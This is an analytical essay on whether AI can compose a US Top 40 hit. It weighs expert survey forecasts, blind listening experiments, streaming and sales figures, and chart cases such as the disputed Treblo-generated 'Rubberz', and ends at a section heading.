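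With averaged curves, the five people's combined 50% date was 2032.4 in 2016 and 2032.7 in 2019. With the median method, it moved from 2026.9 to 2032.3, the opposite direction from the shift the paper reports for the new sample. Five people are too few to show much, but none of this suggests that individual researchers became more hopeful about songs between 2016 and 2019, and the stricter wording may have made them look a little less hopeful than they were. Across all the milestones, not just the song, the people from 2016 who named dates gave longer waits in 2019 than in 2016.

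### Did the date come nearer or recede?

Forecasts of new technology have a reputation for staying the same distance away. One can measure this by dividing the change in the forecast date by the time between surveys:

$$r = \frac{D_2 - D_1}{T_2 - T_1}$$

Each D is a forecast 50% date, and each T is the date of the survey that produced it. If r is 0, researchers kept forecasting the same calendar year, so the wait shrank as time passed. If r is 1, the wait stayed the same length. If r is negative, the forecast date moved earlier.

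Between 2016 and 2019, the forecast date from the averaged curves moved 0.1 years later over 3.35 years, so r is about 0.03. The forecast stayed around the start of 2028, and the wait fell from 11.4 years to 8.2. The median method gives an r of −2.3, meaning the forecast date moved 2.3 years earlier for each year that passed. The mismatched headline figures give 0.99, meaning the date moved almost a year later for each year that passed. For the five people who answered twice, the averaged curves give 0.09.

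For 2016 to 2023, we can only put upper limits on r. The 2023 forecast date for the Top 40 song was no later than late 2033, so r was at most 0.8. The date for the artist imitation was no later than the end of 2028, so r was at most about 0.25. Both songs were therefore forecast to be fewer years away in 2023 than in 2016, and the wait for the artist imitation had fallen by more than half.

The forecast date for a Top 40 song had probably moved somewhat later, though. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with their 2016 forecasts and found that 15 had moved later by the 2022 and 2023 surveys and only three had moved earlier. Their comparison doesn't name the 18, and the 2016 survey had 32 tasks, so the song may not be one of them. If its forecast moved like most of theirs, its 2023 date was after late 2027, probably between 2028 and 2033. In that case, the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected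 the song slightly later than those surveyed in 2016, even though they were more optimistic than those surveyed in 2022.

The survey method also tends to push dates later, even when respondents are no more pessimistic. Respondents give a number of years from now, and the fitted curves start at zero, so the 50% date always falls after the survey. The date for a task that AI can already do therefore moves later with every new survey. Poker is the clearest case. Zhang and colleagues counted the World Series of Poker milestone as achieved in July 2019, when a program called Pluribus beat top professionals, and dropped it from their own survey. AI Impacts kept every task on its list, including any the team thought AI had already done. In the journal version's chart, poker is among the 11 tasks whose dates moved later between 2022 and 2023, four years after the match. A date of 2028 or 2033 for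 the Top 40 song therefore doesn't prove that no system could have written one in 2023.

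## What generators could produce, and what listening experiments show

For most of the period since 2016, no system could produce a finished song that a listener would mistake for a professional recording. In late 2023, when AI Impacts ran its third survey, software could generate clean instrumental music from a written description but was only beginning to produce songs with singing. By the following summer, anyone could get a complete song with vocals from Suno or Udio in a few minutes.

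| Period | Best finished audio | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | No complete songs; systems mostly wrote notes for people to perform | May–June 2016 |
| 2020 | OpenAI's Jukebox (April): singing with backing music, but noisy and slow to make | September 2019 to March 2020, just before Jukebox |
| 2023 | Clear instrumental music from MusicLM and MusicGen; early songs with vocals from Suno | June–August 2022; late 2023 |
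| 2024 | Complete songs with vocals from Suno v3, Suno v3.5 and Udio | December 2024 |
| 2025 to 2026 | Full-length songs with more natural singing, from several companies | – |

Since 2024, the open question has been whether AI songs are good enough. Researchers have studied this by playing them to people who don't know where the music came from.

### Telling the songs apart

The streaming service Deezer commissioned the best-known of these tests from the research firm Ipsos, which surveyed 9,000 adults online in eight countries from 6 to 10 October 2025. Each person heard three tracks and judged whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% "failed". All three were rock, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), with two made by AI software and the third taken from a 1970 album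 by the British band Juicy Lucy.

The 97% figure is high in large part because of how the test was scored. As O'Brien explained in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, participants passed only if they got all three tracks right, so someone with two correct answers failed. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would have a one in eight chance of passing, so 87.5% of coin-tossers would fail. Only 3% of the real listeners passed, which is too low for random guessing alone to explain. Perhaps the tracks were misleading, or many people assumed that only one of the three could be artificial, in which case they were bound to fail. A "don't know" option, if Ipsos offered one, would also have lowered the pass rate.

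O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people. One got all three right, about what guessing would produce, and 43% of all the answers were correct. Several told him that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trick and called it real. Ten people are too few to overturn a survey of 9,000, but all 9,000 judged the same three recordings, and a different three might have given a very different result. Deezer also has an interest in the matter, because it has built a tool for detecting AI music and applied for patents on it.

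*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used more music and a better design. It paired songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025 with recordings by independent artists on the music site Jamendo, from a collection that predates commercial generators. Each listener judged four pairs, each with one AI song and one human recording. Two pairs combined songs chosen at random from five genres, and two combined songs of the same genre that a computer model of audio similarity had rated as very close. For each pair, listeners could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither was AI, or that they couldn't tell.

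A fifth pair consisted of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a song whose opening line says it isn't human. The team kept only people who recognised the Beethoven, got this pair right and had never heard any of the other songs, which left 308 of the 653 who had logged in.

When these listeners picked one song as the AI song, they were right 53% of the time on random pairs, no better than guessing. They were right 66% of the time on similar pairs and 75% on similar pairs with lyrics. These rates exclude the 43% of answers that were "both", "neither" or "can't tell", which were always wrong. Counting all answers, listeners were right 34% of the time.

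The difference between random and similar pairs makes sense, because a listener comparing a metal song with a hip-hop song mostly notices genre. When two songs share a style, the singing and production stand out, and listeners who answered correctly mentioned those more often than listeners who answered wrongly. Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who knew about AI music services. A new pop single has lyrics and usually reaches people among similar songs, so the 75% is probably the most relevant figure for the Top 40. However, it is based on fewer than ten pairs, and the AI songs came from Suno versions already out by February 2025.

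### Liking them

Listeners may still enjoy a song they can identify as AI-made, and the charts count their plays and purchases either way. Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) tested listeners' preferences in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*. They recruited more than 2,500 people through the survey platform Prolific, all fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used streaming services. The researchers made music with 12 generators, using tags from Jamendo recordings, then played participants pairs of clips with the same tags and asked which they preferred. Suno v3.5, Suno v3 and Udio, which the researchers used between May and July 2024, all ranked above the Jamendo recordings.

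The size of the preference matters here. The team gave each generator a strength score s, and the gap between two scores determines how often listeners would choose one over the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Suno v3.5 scored 1.18 and Udio 0.58. If the scores of all thirteen sources sum to zero, as is conventional, Jamendo's is about 0.50. On that rough estimate, listeners would choose Suno v3.5 over Jamendo two times in three, but Udio only 52% of the time. The 7,800 comparisons covered 78 pairings, with 100 comparisons each, so Udio's lead over Jamendo could easily be chance.

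The clips are a bigger limitation. Many of the generators couldn't produce longer pieces or vocals, so Grötschla and colleagues used only ten-second instrumental clips, taking the most energetic ten seconds of longer tracks. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about how listeners would judge a generated chorus, lyric or singing voice.

In 2024, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement played pop and electronic dance songs to 1,248 German-speaking people who regularly listened to those genres (*When Music is Made by AI*, 2026). Some heard human songs and others heard AI songs, and only some were told how the music was made. Listeners generally couldn't tell the difference. Those who weren't told slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay as much for them as for human songs. Those who were told were less keen to hear an AI song again and would pay less for it. The drop came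 mainly from pop listeners, according to the team's summary, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026). In the team's earlier experiment, with 425 people and only electronic dance music, telling listeners how the music was made had no effect.

This is the best evidence that AI pop had reached an ordinary professional standard by 2024, but it is a working paper and its listeners were German speakers. For the capability test, only the answers from listeners who didn't know the songs' origin are relevant.

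Marketing professor Andrew Edelblum and his student Joshua Poe found a similar difference between what listeners like and what they are willing to support. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) reports that 88% of people in their studies said they preferred human-made music in the abstract. Within 60 seconds of listening, that preference disappeared, and people rated an AI song as highly as one labelled "human-made". But they remained 15–25% less willing to endorse it by replaying it, looking up the artist or sharing it. Those habits produce streams and sales, so a song publicly known to be AI-made starts at a disadvantage on the Hot 100 regardless of how it sounds.

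Results also depend a good deal on which AI songs researchers choose. *Melody or Machine* (2025), a paper on detecting synthetic music, reports results from a blind voting site where people compared two songs for realism. The paper's Riffusion and Udio songs scored higher than the human ones. Its Udio songs scored 1,093 on the site's rating scale, against 887 for Udio songs from an existing benchmark. That gap means listeners would pick the paper's Udio songs over the benchmark's about 77% of the time. Researchers who used the benchmark songs could have concluded that AI music was far from ready.

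### Why passing for human is a low bar

Systems that were nothing like Suno, and could not have produced a pop single, have written music that listeners struggled to tell from human work. According to *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), DeepBach, a system from 2017, wrote chorales that were hard to distinguish from Bach's own. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* reports a blind test in which listeners with at least three years of conservatory-level training were essentially at chance on excerpts from a small generator that had learned a personal style from a limited body of music. They also misidentified most of the human excerpts.

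It also matters which human songs listeners confuse AI songs with. Jamendo's independent artists and a 1970 album track are fair examples of human music, but most human music never comes close to the Top 40. Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving 50,000 AI tracks a day, about 34% of all new tracks. That leaves roughly 97,000 tracks a day that weren't fully AI-generated, or 35 million a year. If 350 of them reached the Top 40, about one in 100,000 would be a hit, so a generator could make songs indistinguishable from typical human songs without matching the hits. A Scientific American writer who had no urge to play an AI song on repeat made the same point, adding that "most songs don't" have that effect.

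Experiments that compare averages can be misleading about hits, which come from the extreme top of the range. If the quality of human songs follows a bell curve and only the best one in 100,000 is good enough to be a hit, the bar is about 4.3 standard deviations above the human average. Suppose a generator's average song is 0.3 standard deviations better than the human average, but its songs vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1. Listeners who always chose the better of two songs, one from each source, would pick the generator's 59% of the time. Yet only about one in 2.8 million of its songs would clear the bar, so each would be 28 times less likely than a human song to be a hit.

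The reverse can happen too. A generator with an average 0.3 below the human one and a spread of 1.2 would win only 42% of comparisons, but one in 14,000 of its songs would be hit material. Nobody has measured the spread for real generators. Many listeners complain that AI music is generic, and if they are right, the first case is closer to the truth.

### What "good enough" can mean

In the bell-curve example, a song's quality decides whether it becomes a hit. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested that assumption in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running the same music market several times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Participants chose songs to play, rated each from one to five stars, and could then download it.

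The team randomly assigned people to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, the team split people further among eight "worlds", and they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads, so the eight worlds were like separate histories of the same 48 songs with similar audiences. The team used a song's share of downloads in the independent condition as its measure of quality, because people there couldn't see what others had downloaded.

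They ran this twice. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the download counts alongside. In the second, people in the social influence condition saw a single list with the most downloaded songs at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. To measure how unpredictable a song's success was, the researchers took its market share m in each world and averaged the differences between every pair of worlds:

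$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\left|m_{i,j}-m_{i,k}\right|$$

In this formula, i is the song, j and k are two of the eight worlds, and 28 is the number of pairs of worlds. A song with 10% of the downloads in four worlds and 2% in the other four would have a u of about 4.6 percentage points. If quality fully determined success, u would be close to zero.

In both experiments, songs' market shares differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in the independent group. Both the differences between worlds and the gap between popular and unpopular songs grew when the list was in order of popularity. Better songs did better on average, and the best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable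 market shares, since a good song might win by a wide margin in one world and only do well in another.

Salganik and colleagues note that their market, unlike the real one, had few songs, and that participants could take part only once and couldn't talk to each other. They expect social influence to be far stronger in the real world, where advertising and media attention also play a part. If so, quality predicts success on the Hot 100 less well than it did on their website.

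A song's chance of reaching the Top 40 therefore rises with its quality but also depends on luck and promotion. The most sensible meaning of "good enough" is that a song has about the same chance, with the same promotion, as songs that did chart had when they came out. Requiring only that it would chart in at least one of many possible histories would let a middling song pass, while requiring that it would chart in all of them would exclude many real hits. This definition makes the capability test a little easier than it first appears, because some songs in the Top 40 are no better than others that missed it. A song still has to meet some standard of quality, because the worst songs rarely did well in any world.

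The independent condition would also make a good capability test. Researchers could mix AI songs with unreleased singles from record labels, hide the names, let people download what they liked, and later compare the AI songs' download ranks with those of the singles that charted. No one appears to have published such a test.

### One song in ten million

A generator might produce hit-quality songs extremely rarely and still produce them often, because it produces so much. Suno's users make about 7 million songs a day, according to investor documents that Billboard obtained, as 6AM Group's *Suno’s AI Music Uploads Surpass Spotify’s Entire Catalog Every Two Weeks* reports. Suppose that one in ten million is hit material:

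$$7{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.7 \text{ a day}$$

That would be about five a week and 255 a year, with a 50% chance of at least one on any given day. The rate of one in ten million is invented, and the true rate could be much higher or zero.

Most of these songs would never reach the public. In July 2026 Deezer was receiving 90,000 AI tracks a day, according to BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere*. Even if every one came from Suno, that would be about 1.3% of Suno's reported output. At that rate, if users uploaded songs without regard to quality, about three of the 255 would be released each year. Users are surely more selective than that, but many are making a joke or a birthday present and wouldn't think of releasing it. The released songs also face a lot of competition. According to Kielty (2026), in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study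 Finds*, the music promotion service SubmitHub analysed more than a million songs released in July 2026 and classed 23.2% as entirely AI-generated.

Someone would have to find the hit among the other songs. At two minutes a song, one day of Suno's output would take 27 years to play. Software could narrow the search, but even a filter that passed every hit and only one dud in a thousand would let through about 7,000 duds a day along with the 0.7 hits. A song it approved would have a one in 10,000 chance of being hit material. The Music Lab results give little reason to think that experts could then pick out the hit by ear.

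The survey question doesn't limit how many songs a person can choose from, but there has to be a limit for the system to get credit for a hit, because a program that wrote random notes forever would eventually write one too. One way to measure the person's contribution is to count the yes-or-no choices needed to reach the right song. Finding one song in ten takes about three, one in a thousand about ten, and one in ten million about 23. A user who picks one song in ten has plainly just chosen a favourite from what the system composed, but when the hit is one in ten million, most of the credit belongs to whoever found it.

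AI Impacts' definition of "feasible" suggests a reasonable place to draw the line. Within its one-year limit, a well-funded lab could generate a few thousand songs and pay a listening panel to choose among them. Grötschla and colleagues collected 7,800 judgements of preference in a single academic study. If a panel making about that many judgements could reliably find a song as good as those that chart, it seems fair to say that the system can compose one. That claim would be harder to defend if the lab needed ten million songs. Human songwriters as a group would fail this standard at the rate of one in 100,000 supposed earlier, but that rate covers everyone who uploads a song. The writers whom labels employ presumably do much better, and the survey team meant to compare machines with them.

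### When the capability test was plausibly met

The earliest defensible date for a working system is spring 2024, when Suno v3 and Udio appeared. Listeners preferred both to independent artists' recordings, at least when they heard ten seconds of each, and Friedrichsen and colleagues found that pop and dance listeners liked AI songs slightly more than human ones that year. A strict reading of the survey's definition of "feasible" moves the date back a year, to spring 2023, because Google or OpenAI had far more money and computing power than Suno, a start-up.

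The AI voices are one reason to choose a later date. Listeners comparing similar songs with lyrics could still identify Suno's three times in four when they gave a definite answer. The Suno songs were ones that users had posted up to February 2025. A recognisable AI voice needn't keep a song out of the charts, but someone who expects a hit to sound like a professional singer might choose the generators of 2025 and 2026. By then a few AI songs had also appeared on Billboard's component charts. The plausible range for a working system is therefore early 2024 to 2026, and the studies of how much listeners liked the songs point to the earlier half.

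A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still doubt that AI can write a Top 40 song. The studies that identify their human songs compared AI music with songs by independent artists or an old album track, never with current hits. Listeners heard each song once, and often only part of it, whereas a hit has to hold up over dozens of plays. The preference studies measured typical songs, so they can't show how good the best ones are.

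Listening figures seem to support the sceptic. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that AI tracks made up a third of new uploads in August 2026 but less than 0.5% of listening. Deezer had reported about 0.5% the previous autumn and judged that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, which would leave as little as 0.15% from real listeners. If generated songs were as good as human ones, we might expect people to play them more.

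The gap between AI's share of uploads and its share of streams is weaker evidence against AI music than it looks. Uploads count only new songs, while streams include the whole back catalogue, so even excellent new songs would have a small share. Most human uploads also get hardly any plays, and nobody promotes the average AI track. Deezer also removes AI songs from its recommendations and editorial playlists, where listeners would be most likely to find them. The low share is good evidence that the typical AI upload isn't a hit, but the milestone requires only one song, and the best candidate may be an unreleased one that a user made for private use.

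## AI-generated songs on the US charts

As of December 2026, no AI-generated song is known to have reached the top 40 of the Hot 100. The closest is "Rubberz", a synth-pop single by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, which was at No. 58 in early August 2026. Other AI songs have placed higher on smaller charts, and the headlines about an AI "number one" in America refer to those charts.

### Gospel, country and iTunes

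Xania Monet is a fictional R&B and gospel singer. Telisha Jones, a poet and designer from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and uses Suno to create the rest, according to Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026). Monet entered the US charts in September 2025 and was the first AI artist to do so, according to TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart*. Her song "Let Go, Let God" reached No. 21 on Hot Gospel Songs. She also appeared on Adult R&B Airplay, according to Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026). Some station programmers had therefore chosen to play her music. Hallwood Media, a small record label, then signed her in a deal reportedly worth $3 million.

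Suno met the survey's audio condition because it produced the finished recording, including the vocals. If composing means setting someone else's words to music, as Elton John does with Bernie Taupin's lyrics, then Suno also composed "Let Go, Let God". But the survey item describes a system that produces a whole song, with no mention of a lyricist, and the words are a large part of gospel's appeal, so Monet's record is best counted as a partial pass.

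In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by the country act Breaking Rust, went to No. 1 on Country Digital Song Sales. TRT World, Music Times and the technology site TechSpot all name this song, though Pulse Nigeria says the chart-topper was another of the act's songs, "Living on Borrowed Time". Breaking Rust has never claimed to use AI. The evidence that it does is circumstantial: the credits name no human singer, the pictures and video clips are obviously synthetic, and the listed songwriter, Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, otherwise appears only in connection with a project called Def Beats AI. Thubron, in *This AI country singer just became Billboard's number one*, described playing several of the act's clips and mistaking them for parts of the same song.

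That evidence makes it very likely that the voice was AI-generated. It doesn't show who wrote the words, how many versions the maker threw away or how much editing followed, so nobody outside the project can say how much of the work was human.

"Celebrate Me", by an AI persona called IngaRose, reached No. 1 on the US and global iTunes charts in April 2026. Афиша Daily's *ИИ-песня заняла первое место в чарте iTunes*, a Russian report that draws on Forbes, also lists it at No. 1 in the UK, France, Canada and New Zealand. The song had spread on TikTok, where people used it in nearly 300,000 videos, many of them praising the lyrics. IngaRose's account credits Suno for the song but describes the lyrics as human-written and based on true stories. As with Monet, AI generated all the audio, and fans singled out the lyrics, which were credited to a human.

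Five songs by IngaRose, a persona with about 220,000 TikTok followers, were in the US iTunes top 100 at once. This suggests that it doesn't take many purchases to get on that list.

### Why No. 1 in downloads is far from the Top 40

Billboard publishes enough weekly figures to show the distance. The Hot 100 dated 17 October 2026 is a convenient example because the same song led both that chart and the download chart. The figures come from Formosa Deportiva's *Taylor Swifts Patient Zero Spends Second Week at No. 1* (2026), a reprint of Billboard's story. The last row of the table is from an earlier year, when Fenix Flexin's rap group, Shoreline Mafia, reached the very bottom of the chart, according to Radio X.

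| Song | Hot 100 position | US streams in the week | Radio audience | Copies sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift, "Patient Zero" (October 2026) | 1 | 17.4 million | 26.1 million | 8,000 downloads and 134,000 CDs |
| Drake and Don Toliver, "Solar Eclipse" (October 2026) | 5 | 15.1 million | 712,000 | 1,000 |
| Shoreline Mafia, "Heat Stick" (June 2024) | 98 | 6.5 million | negligible | negligible |

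Swift's 8,000 downloads were the most that any song sold in America that week, in any genre. The No. 1 song on a country downloads chart can't have sold more than that in the same week, and it sold fewer if the best-selling download wasn't a country song. "Solar Eclipse" sold an eighth as many copies as Swift's song and was the fifth-biggest song in the US.

The reason is the Hot 100's exchange rate of 100 subscriber streams, or 250 with advertising, to one sale. If listeners picked "Solar Eclipse" themselves each time, its 15.1 million streams earned somewhere between

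$$\frac{15{,}100{,}000}{250} = 60{,}400 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{15{,}100{,}000}{100} = 151{,}000$$

units, depending on how many of the listeners pay for their streaming service. The radio audience added about 1,000 units and the sales another 1,000. Downloads hardly mattered to its rank.

A song that tops the download chart with 8,000 copies sold but has few streams has little more than 8,000 units. The streams that put "Heat Stick" at No. 98 would be worth 26,000 to 65,000 units at the 2026 rates, so the first song would have to sell three to eight times as many copies to match it. The threshold for No. 40 lies between the figures for "Heat Stick" and "Solar Eclipse".

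Breaking Rust entered Billboard's Emerging Artists chart at No. 9 in November 2025 with 1.6 million US streams, a quarter of what "Heat Stick" had needed to barely make the Hot 100 the year before. The chart ranks acts, so the 1.6 million probably covers all of Breaking Rust's songs, not just the hit.

A determined fan base could in principle buy a song into the Top 40, but it would take a daunting number of sales. Downloads of Swift's "Patient Zero" had fallen 88% from the previous week, so it sold about 67,000 in its first week. Swift has one of the most devoted audiences in pop, and those sales were worth roughly as much on the chart as the streams of "Heat Stick" would have been if they had all come from paying subscribers. Billboard also leaves out downloads from artists' own shops, and Luminate discards sales it finds suspicious.

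On this evidence, none of the three songs came near the Hot 100, so they don't bear on the chart test. They are slightly relevant to the capability test, because people paid for these recordings, and buying a download takes more effort than letting a playlist continue.

### "I Run", which never charted

In 2025 "I Run", by the British electronic duo Haven, became the first song made partly with AI that looked likely to enter the Hot 100, after it gained a large following on TikTok. The duo had used Suno to help make the song's distinctive lead vocal. Brooks, in *On America's First AI-Generated Chart Hit*, recounts that the singer Jorja Smith complained that the voice impersonated hers, and that Spotify and other services removed the track before it could chart.

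Some accounts treat "I Run" as an AI hit on the Hot 100, but the evidence doesn't support this, at least for the recording with the Suno vocal. Haven later released a version in which a human voice replaced that vocal, so that version belongs with the AI-assisted records, wherever it placed. Even the original is a doubtful candidate for the Top 40 milestone, because Haven, who are producers, built the track around a generated vocal rather than a system delivering the complete song as an audio file.

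"I Run" shows why the chart record can understate what generators can do. The public liked the song, but a complaint about whose voice it resembled ended its run. Brooks has found that many of Suno's female voices sound like Billie Eilish, Taylor Swift or Rihanna unless the user works to avoid it, so a successful generated song has a fair chance of offending an artist who could take legal action.

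### "Rubberz": release and denials

Fenix Flexin released "Rubberz" on 5 June 2026 through Empire, an independent label in San Francisco. Purps on the Beat is the credited producer. The song sets street-rap lyrics about swiping cards and stacking chips to the sound of 1980s British new wave, and the Los Angeles rapper appears to sing it in an English accent. In January he had said he planned to remake his sound over about two years.

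Listeners suspected that Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" was AI-generated before it was released, based on snippets he had posted. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked him about it on 2 June, he didn't answer, and said instead that he had grown up with this kind of music because his father played it in the mornings. A week later, a podcast host said the rapper had told him the song wasn't AI. Fenix Flexin also denied it himself under a video of an apparently lip-synced performance, writing that he had "recorded same as all music I do", with Auto-Tune, reverb and a fake UK accent. Purps on the Beat denied it too.

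The musicians who spoke to the music magazine POW for *Did Fenix Flexin Make the Song of the Summer* (2026) all believed that Fenix Flexin had used AI, but they disagreed about how much. The extent matters for judging whether AI wrote a Top 40 song, since using AI could mean anything from tuning a vocal to generating the whole song from a typed sentence.

### The reconstruction

In late July the hip-hop producer Medasin posted videos arguing that Treblo had generated all of "Rubberz". Treblo, formerly Sonauto, is a full-song generator from a San Francisco company with four employees. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) gives his three main points: he could easily reproduce the song's vocal style with Treblo, the program repeatedly produced images and phrases that also occur in "Rubberz", and the file name of one audio snippet of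 the song included "Sonauto".

The rapper replied by showing the song's stems, the separate voice, drum, synthesiser and other tracks that a producer mixes into a finished record. Stems would once have been good evidence, because someone with only the finished record wouldn't have had them. Medasin then showed how easily a stem separator splits any existing recording into parts. Fenix Flexin eventually deleted his video.

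Brooks repeated the test independently in early August. When Brooks typed the rapper's name into Treblo, the program produced what Brooks heard as the exact voice on "Rubberz". The lyrics it wrote for an unrelated prompt had similar turns of phrase and imagery. Brooks concluded that someone had written the song by typing a prompt and pressing a button, but thought the ad-libs, the short interjections around the main vocal, were the rapper's own.

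The voice match and the lyrics are weaker evidence than the file name. Treblo's third version recognises the name "Fenix Flexin" and its second version doesn't. If the company trained the third version on music that included "Rubberz", the voice and lyrics would match because the program had copied the hit, and the match wouldn't show how the song was made. The file name doesn't have this problem, because a new model couldn't have added the company's old name to a demo that the rapper himself had posted.

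### The classifier and the co-founder

On Monday 3 August, Treblo released a tool to detect songs made by Treblo. Stereogum gave it the MP3 of "Rubberz" from SoundCloud, and the result was "Very likely Treblo". The company says the tool wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 songs that Treblo did not make.

That number isn't the chance that the verdict on "Rubberz" is wrong. The chance depends also on how plausible the accusation was beforehand. In terms of odds,

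$$\text{odds after the flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

where s is the share of Treblo songs that the tool catches and f is the false positive rate. Treblo's figure for f is 0.0001. Suppose s is 0.9, a guess that makes little difference. The flag then multiplies the odds by 9,000. For a song picked at random from a catalogue where one in 10,000 came from Treblo, the odds after a flag would be about even, and the tool alone would settle nothing. But nobody picked "Rubberz" at random. Someone who had watched Medasin's videos and still gave his theory only one chance in ten would have to move to odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

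The weak point is the error rate, because Treblo measured it and had an obvious interest in being the maker of a hit. The rate is also an average, and a human singer under heavy Auto-Tune and reverb could be harder than most to tell from a generator. If the true rate for songs like this were 1 in 100, the same doubter would end at odds of 10 to 1. Those odds are still strong, and the file name is additional evidence.

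Treblo's co-founder, Ryan Tremblay, was more careful than the headlines, writing that someone "appears to have used our model to find a sound" that had connected with millions of people, which he called exciting. Gazetteer SF's *How San Francisco gave 'Rubberz' its bounce* paraphrases him as confirming that the service had probably generated the entire track, but the words it quotes could also mean that Treblo generated a demo that the rapper then sang over.

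### The admission, and what the generator made

By 7 August Fenix Flexin had changed his account, and Catlin (2026), in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With*, presented this as a confession after months of denial. But Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI to Make Viral* reports that he wrote on Instagram that he had never denied using AI, only that it had any part in the recording process, and that he hadn't known what the app was until after the mix. He added that there was nothing wrong with using new technology as a tool.

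The first of those claims is hard to reconcile with his statement in June, when he denied an accusation of using AI and said he had recorded as usual. Since his admission, both sides agree that AI software had a part in the song, but they disagree about the voice.

If Medasin and Brooks are right, Treblo wrote the words and music, sang them and produced the backing, while the rapper chose the result and added ad-libs. The song would then meet the composition condition better than any of the songs with human lyricists, and would nearly meet the audio condition. A strict scorer could object to the ad-libs, but they probably weren't what made the record a hit.

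If the rapper sang the lead himself on a song that Treblo wrote, the record is still AI-generated in its main creative elements. But it would fail the audio condition, because the released file would contain his vocals, which the system didn't output. This interpretation would make the statement "it had nothing to do with the recording" true.

The first reading is much more likely. The classifier examined the released audio, not a demo, and a human lead vocal should make it less likely to flag a recording. Two independent users also got the same voice from the program. The only evidence against this reading is the word of someone who had already changed his story. It is unknown how many songs he generated before he found this one, or whether he typed the prompt himself. If it took him a few dozen attempts, his choice contributed little to the result, for the reasons given earlier about selection.

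### How high it went, and why

"Rubberz" entered the Hot 100 within weeks of its release and climbed slowly. The rapper's publicity from Audible Treats (2026) lists a peak of No. 63, but a few days into August Stereogum and Brooks both reported it at No. 58, and Brooks counted that as its seventh week of climbing. No. 58 is the highest reported position. Complex calls it the peak, but its article appeared while the song was still on the chart, so the song may have gone a little higher afterwards. It is unlikely to have reached No. 40 unnoticed, given how much attention No. 58 received. In mid-October, REVOLT's *A$AP Rocky prefers making music the old-fashioned way amid AI debate* described "Rubberz" as viral and did not mention it reaching the Top 40.

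According to the same publicity, "Rubberz" was getting 1.2 million streams a day, or 8.4 million a week. That is between the 6.5 million that put "Heat Stick" at No. 98 and the 15.1 million that put "Solar Eclipse" at No. 5, which is consistent with a place in the middle of the chart. The publicity doesn't separate American streams from foreign ones, so the US figure was probably lower. It also lists the song at No. 23 among all songs on Apple Music and at No. 24 on rhythmic radio, a format that plays hip-hop, R&B and dance music. The song was therefore already in the top 40 on Apple Music while it was in the sixties on the Hot 100.

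Neither list satisfies the chart test, because Apple Music is a single service and rhythmic radio is a different format from Top 40 radio. They do suggest that "Rubberz" missed by a modest margin, and that more radio play could have narrowed it.

The novelty of a machine-made hit can't have been the whole attraction of "Rubberz", because the song rose for seven weeks and its singer insisted for most of that time that it wasn't AI. But people suspected AI from the start, and some surely played the song to judge for themselves, much as listeners were curious about the scandal in the imaginary case of "Toaster Heart". Critics disagreed about its merits. Stereogum's writer thought it "genuinely terrible", while Brooks kept singing the hook.

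Fenix Flexin already had a following, a label and a platform for promotion, which a generator doesn't supply. These helped the song, but only to a limited extent. The song, which Treblo probably wrote, reached No. 58, 40 places higher than his group's earlier entry, which used far more conventional material. One comparison between a group's song and a solo single can't show whether the difference came from the song itself, the year, the TikTok trend or luck. If luck matters as much as it did in the Music Lab experiment, the song could have reached No. 38 with a slightly better week on social media.

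### Hits that used AI as a tool

AI was used to make US Top 40 hits well before "Rubberz". The best-known example is the Beatles' "Now and Then", from 2023. John Lennon had recorded the song as a home demo on which his piano partly obscured his voice. AI software isolated the voice so that the surviving Beatles could build a new record around it. The record doesn't count as a Top 40 song written by AI, because Lennon, not the software, wrote the song.

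The technique is closely related to the stem separator that Medasin used against Fenix Flexin's stems. The same kind of program can recover a human performance or produce false evidence of one, and its use in a production is very weak evidence of who wrote the song.

Other songs are harder to classify. Charli XCX's "No One Lasts Forever", the last track on her album *Music, Fashion, Film*, includes sounds from Concatenator, an AI plugin that makes audio mosaics. People composed the song, so it is AI-assisted. The rapper Tyga, who shares a label with Fenix Flexin, told an interviewer in August 2026 that AI had made some synthesiser and guitar parts on his album *$TARFACE*, and that the writing and vocals were his. If so, his songs are also AI-assisted. But Brooks, following Medasin, classes Tyga's 1980s-style songs as Treblo creations, and after "Rubberz" a rapper's own description of his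 methods can't settle the question.

### The chart test at the end of 2026

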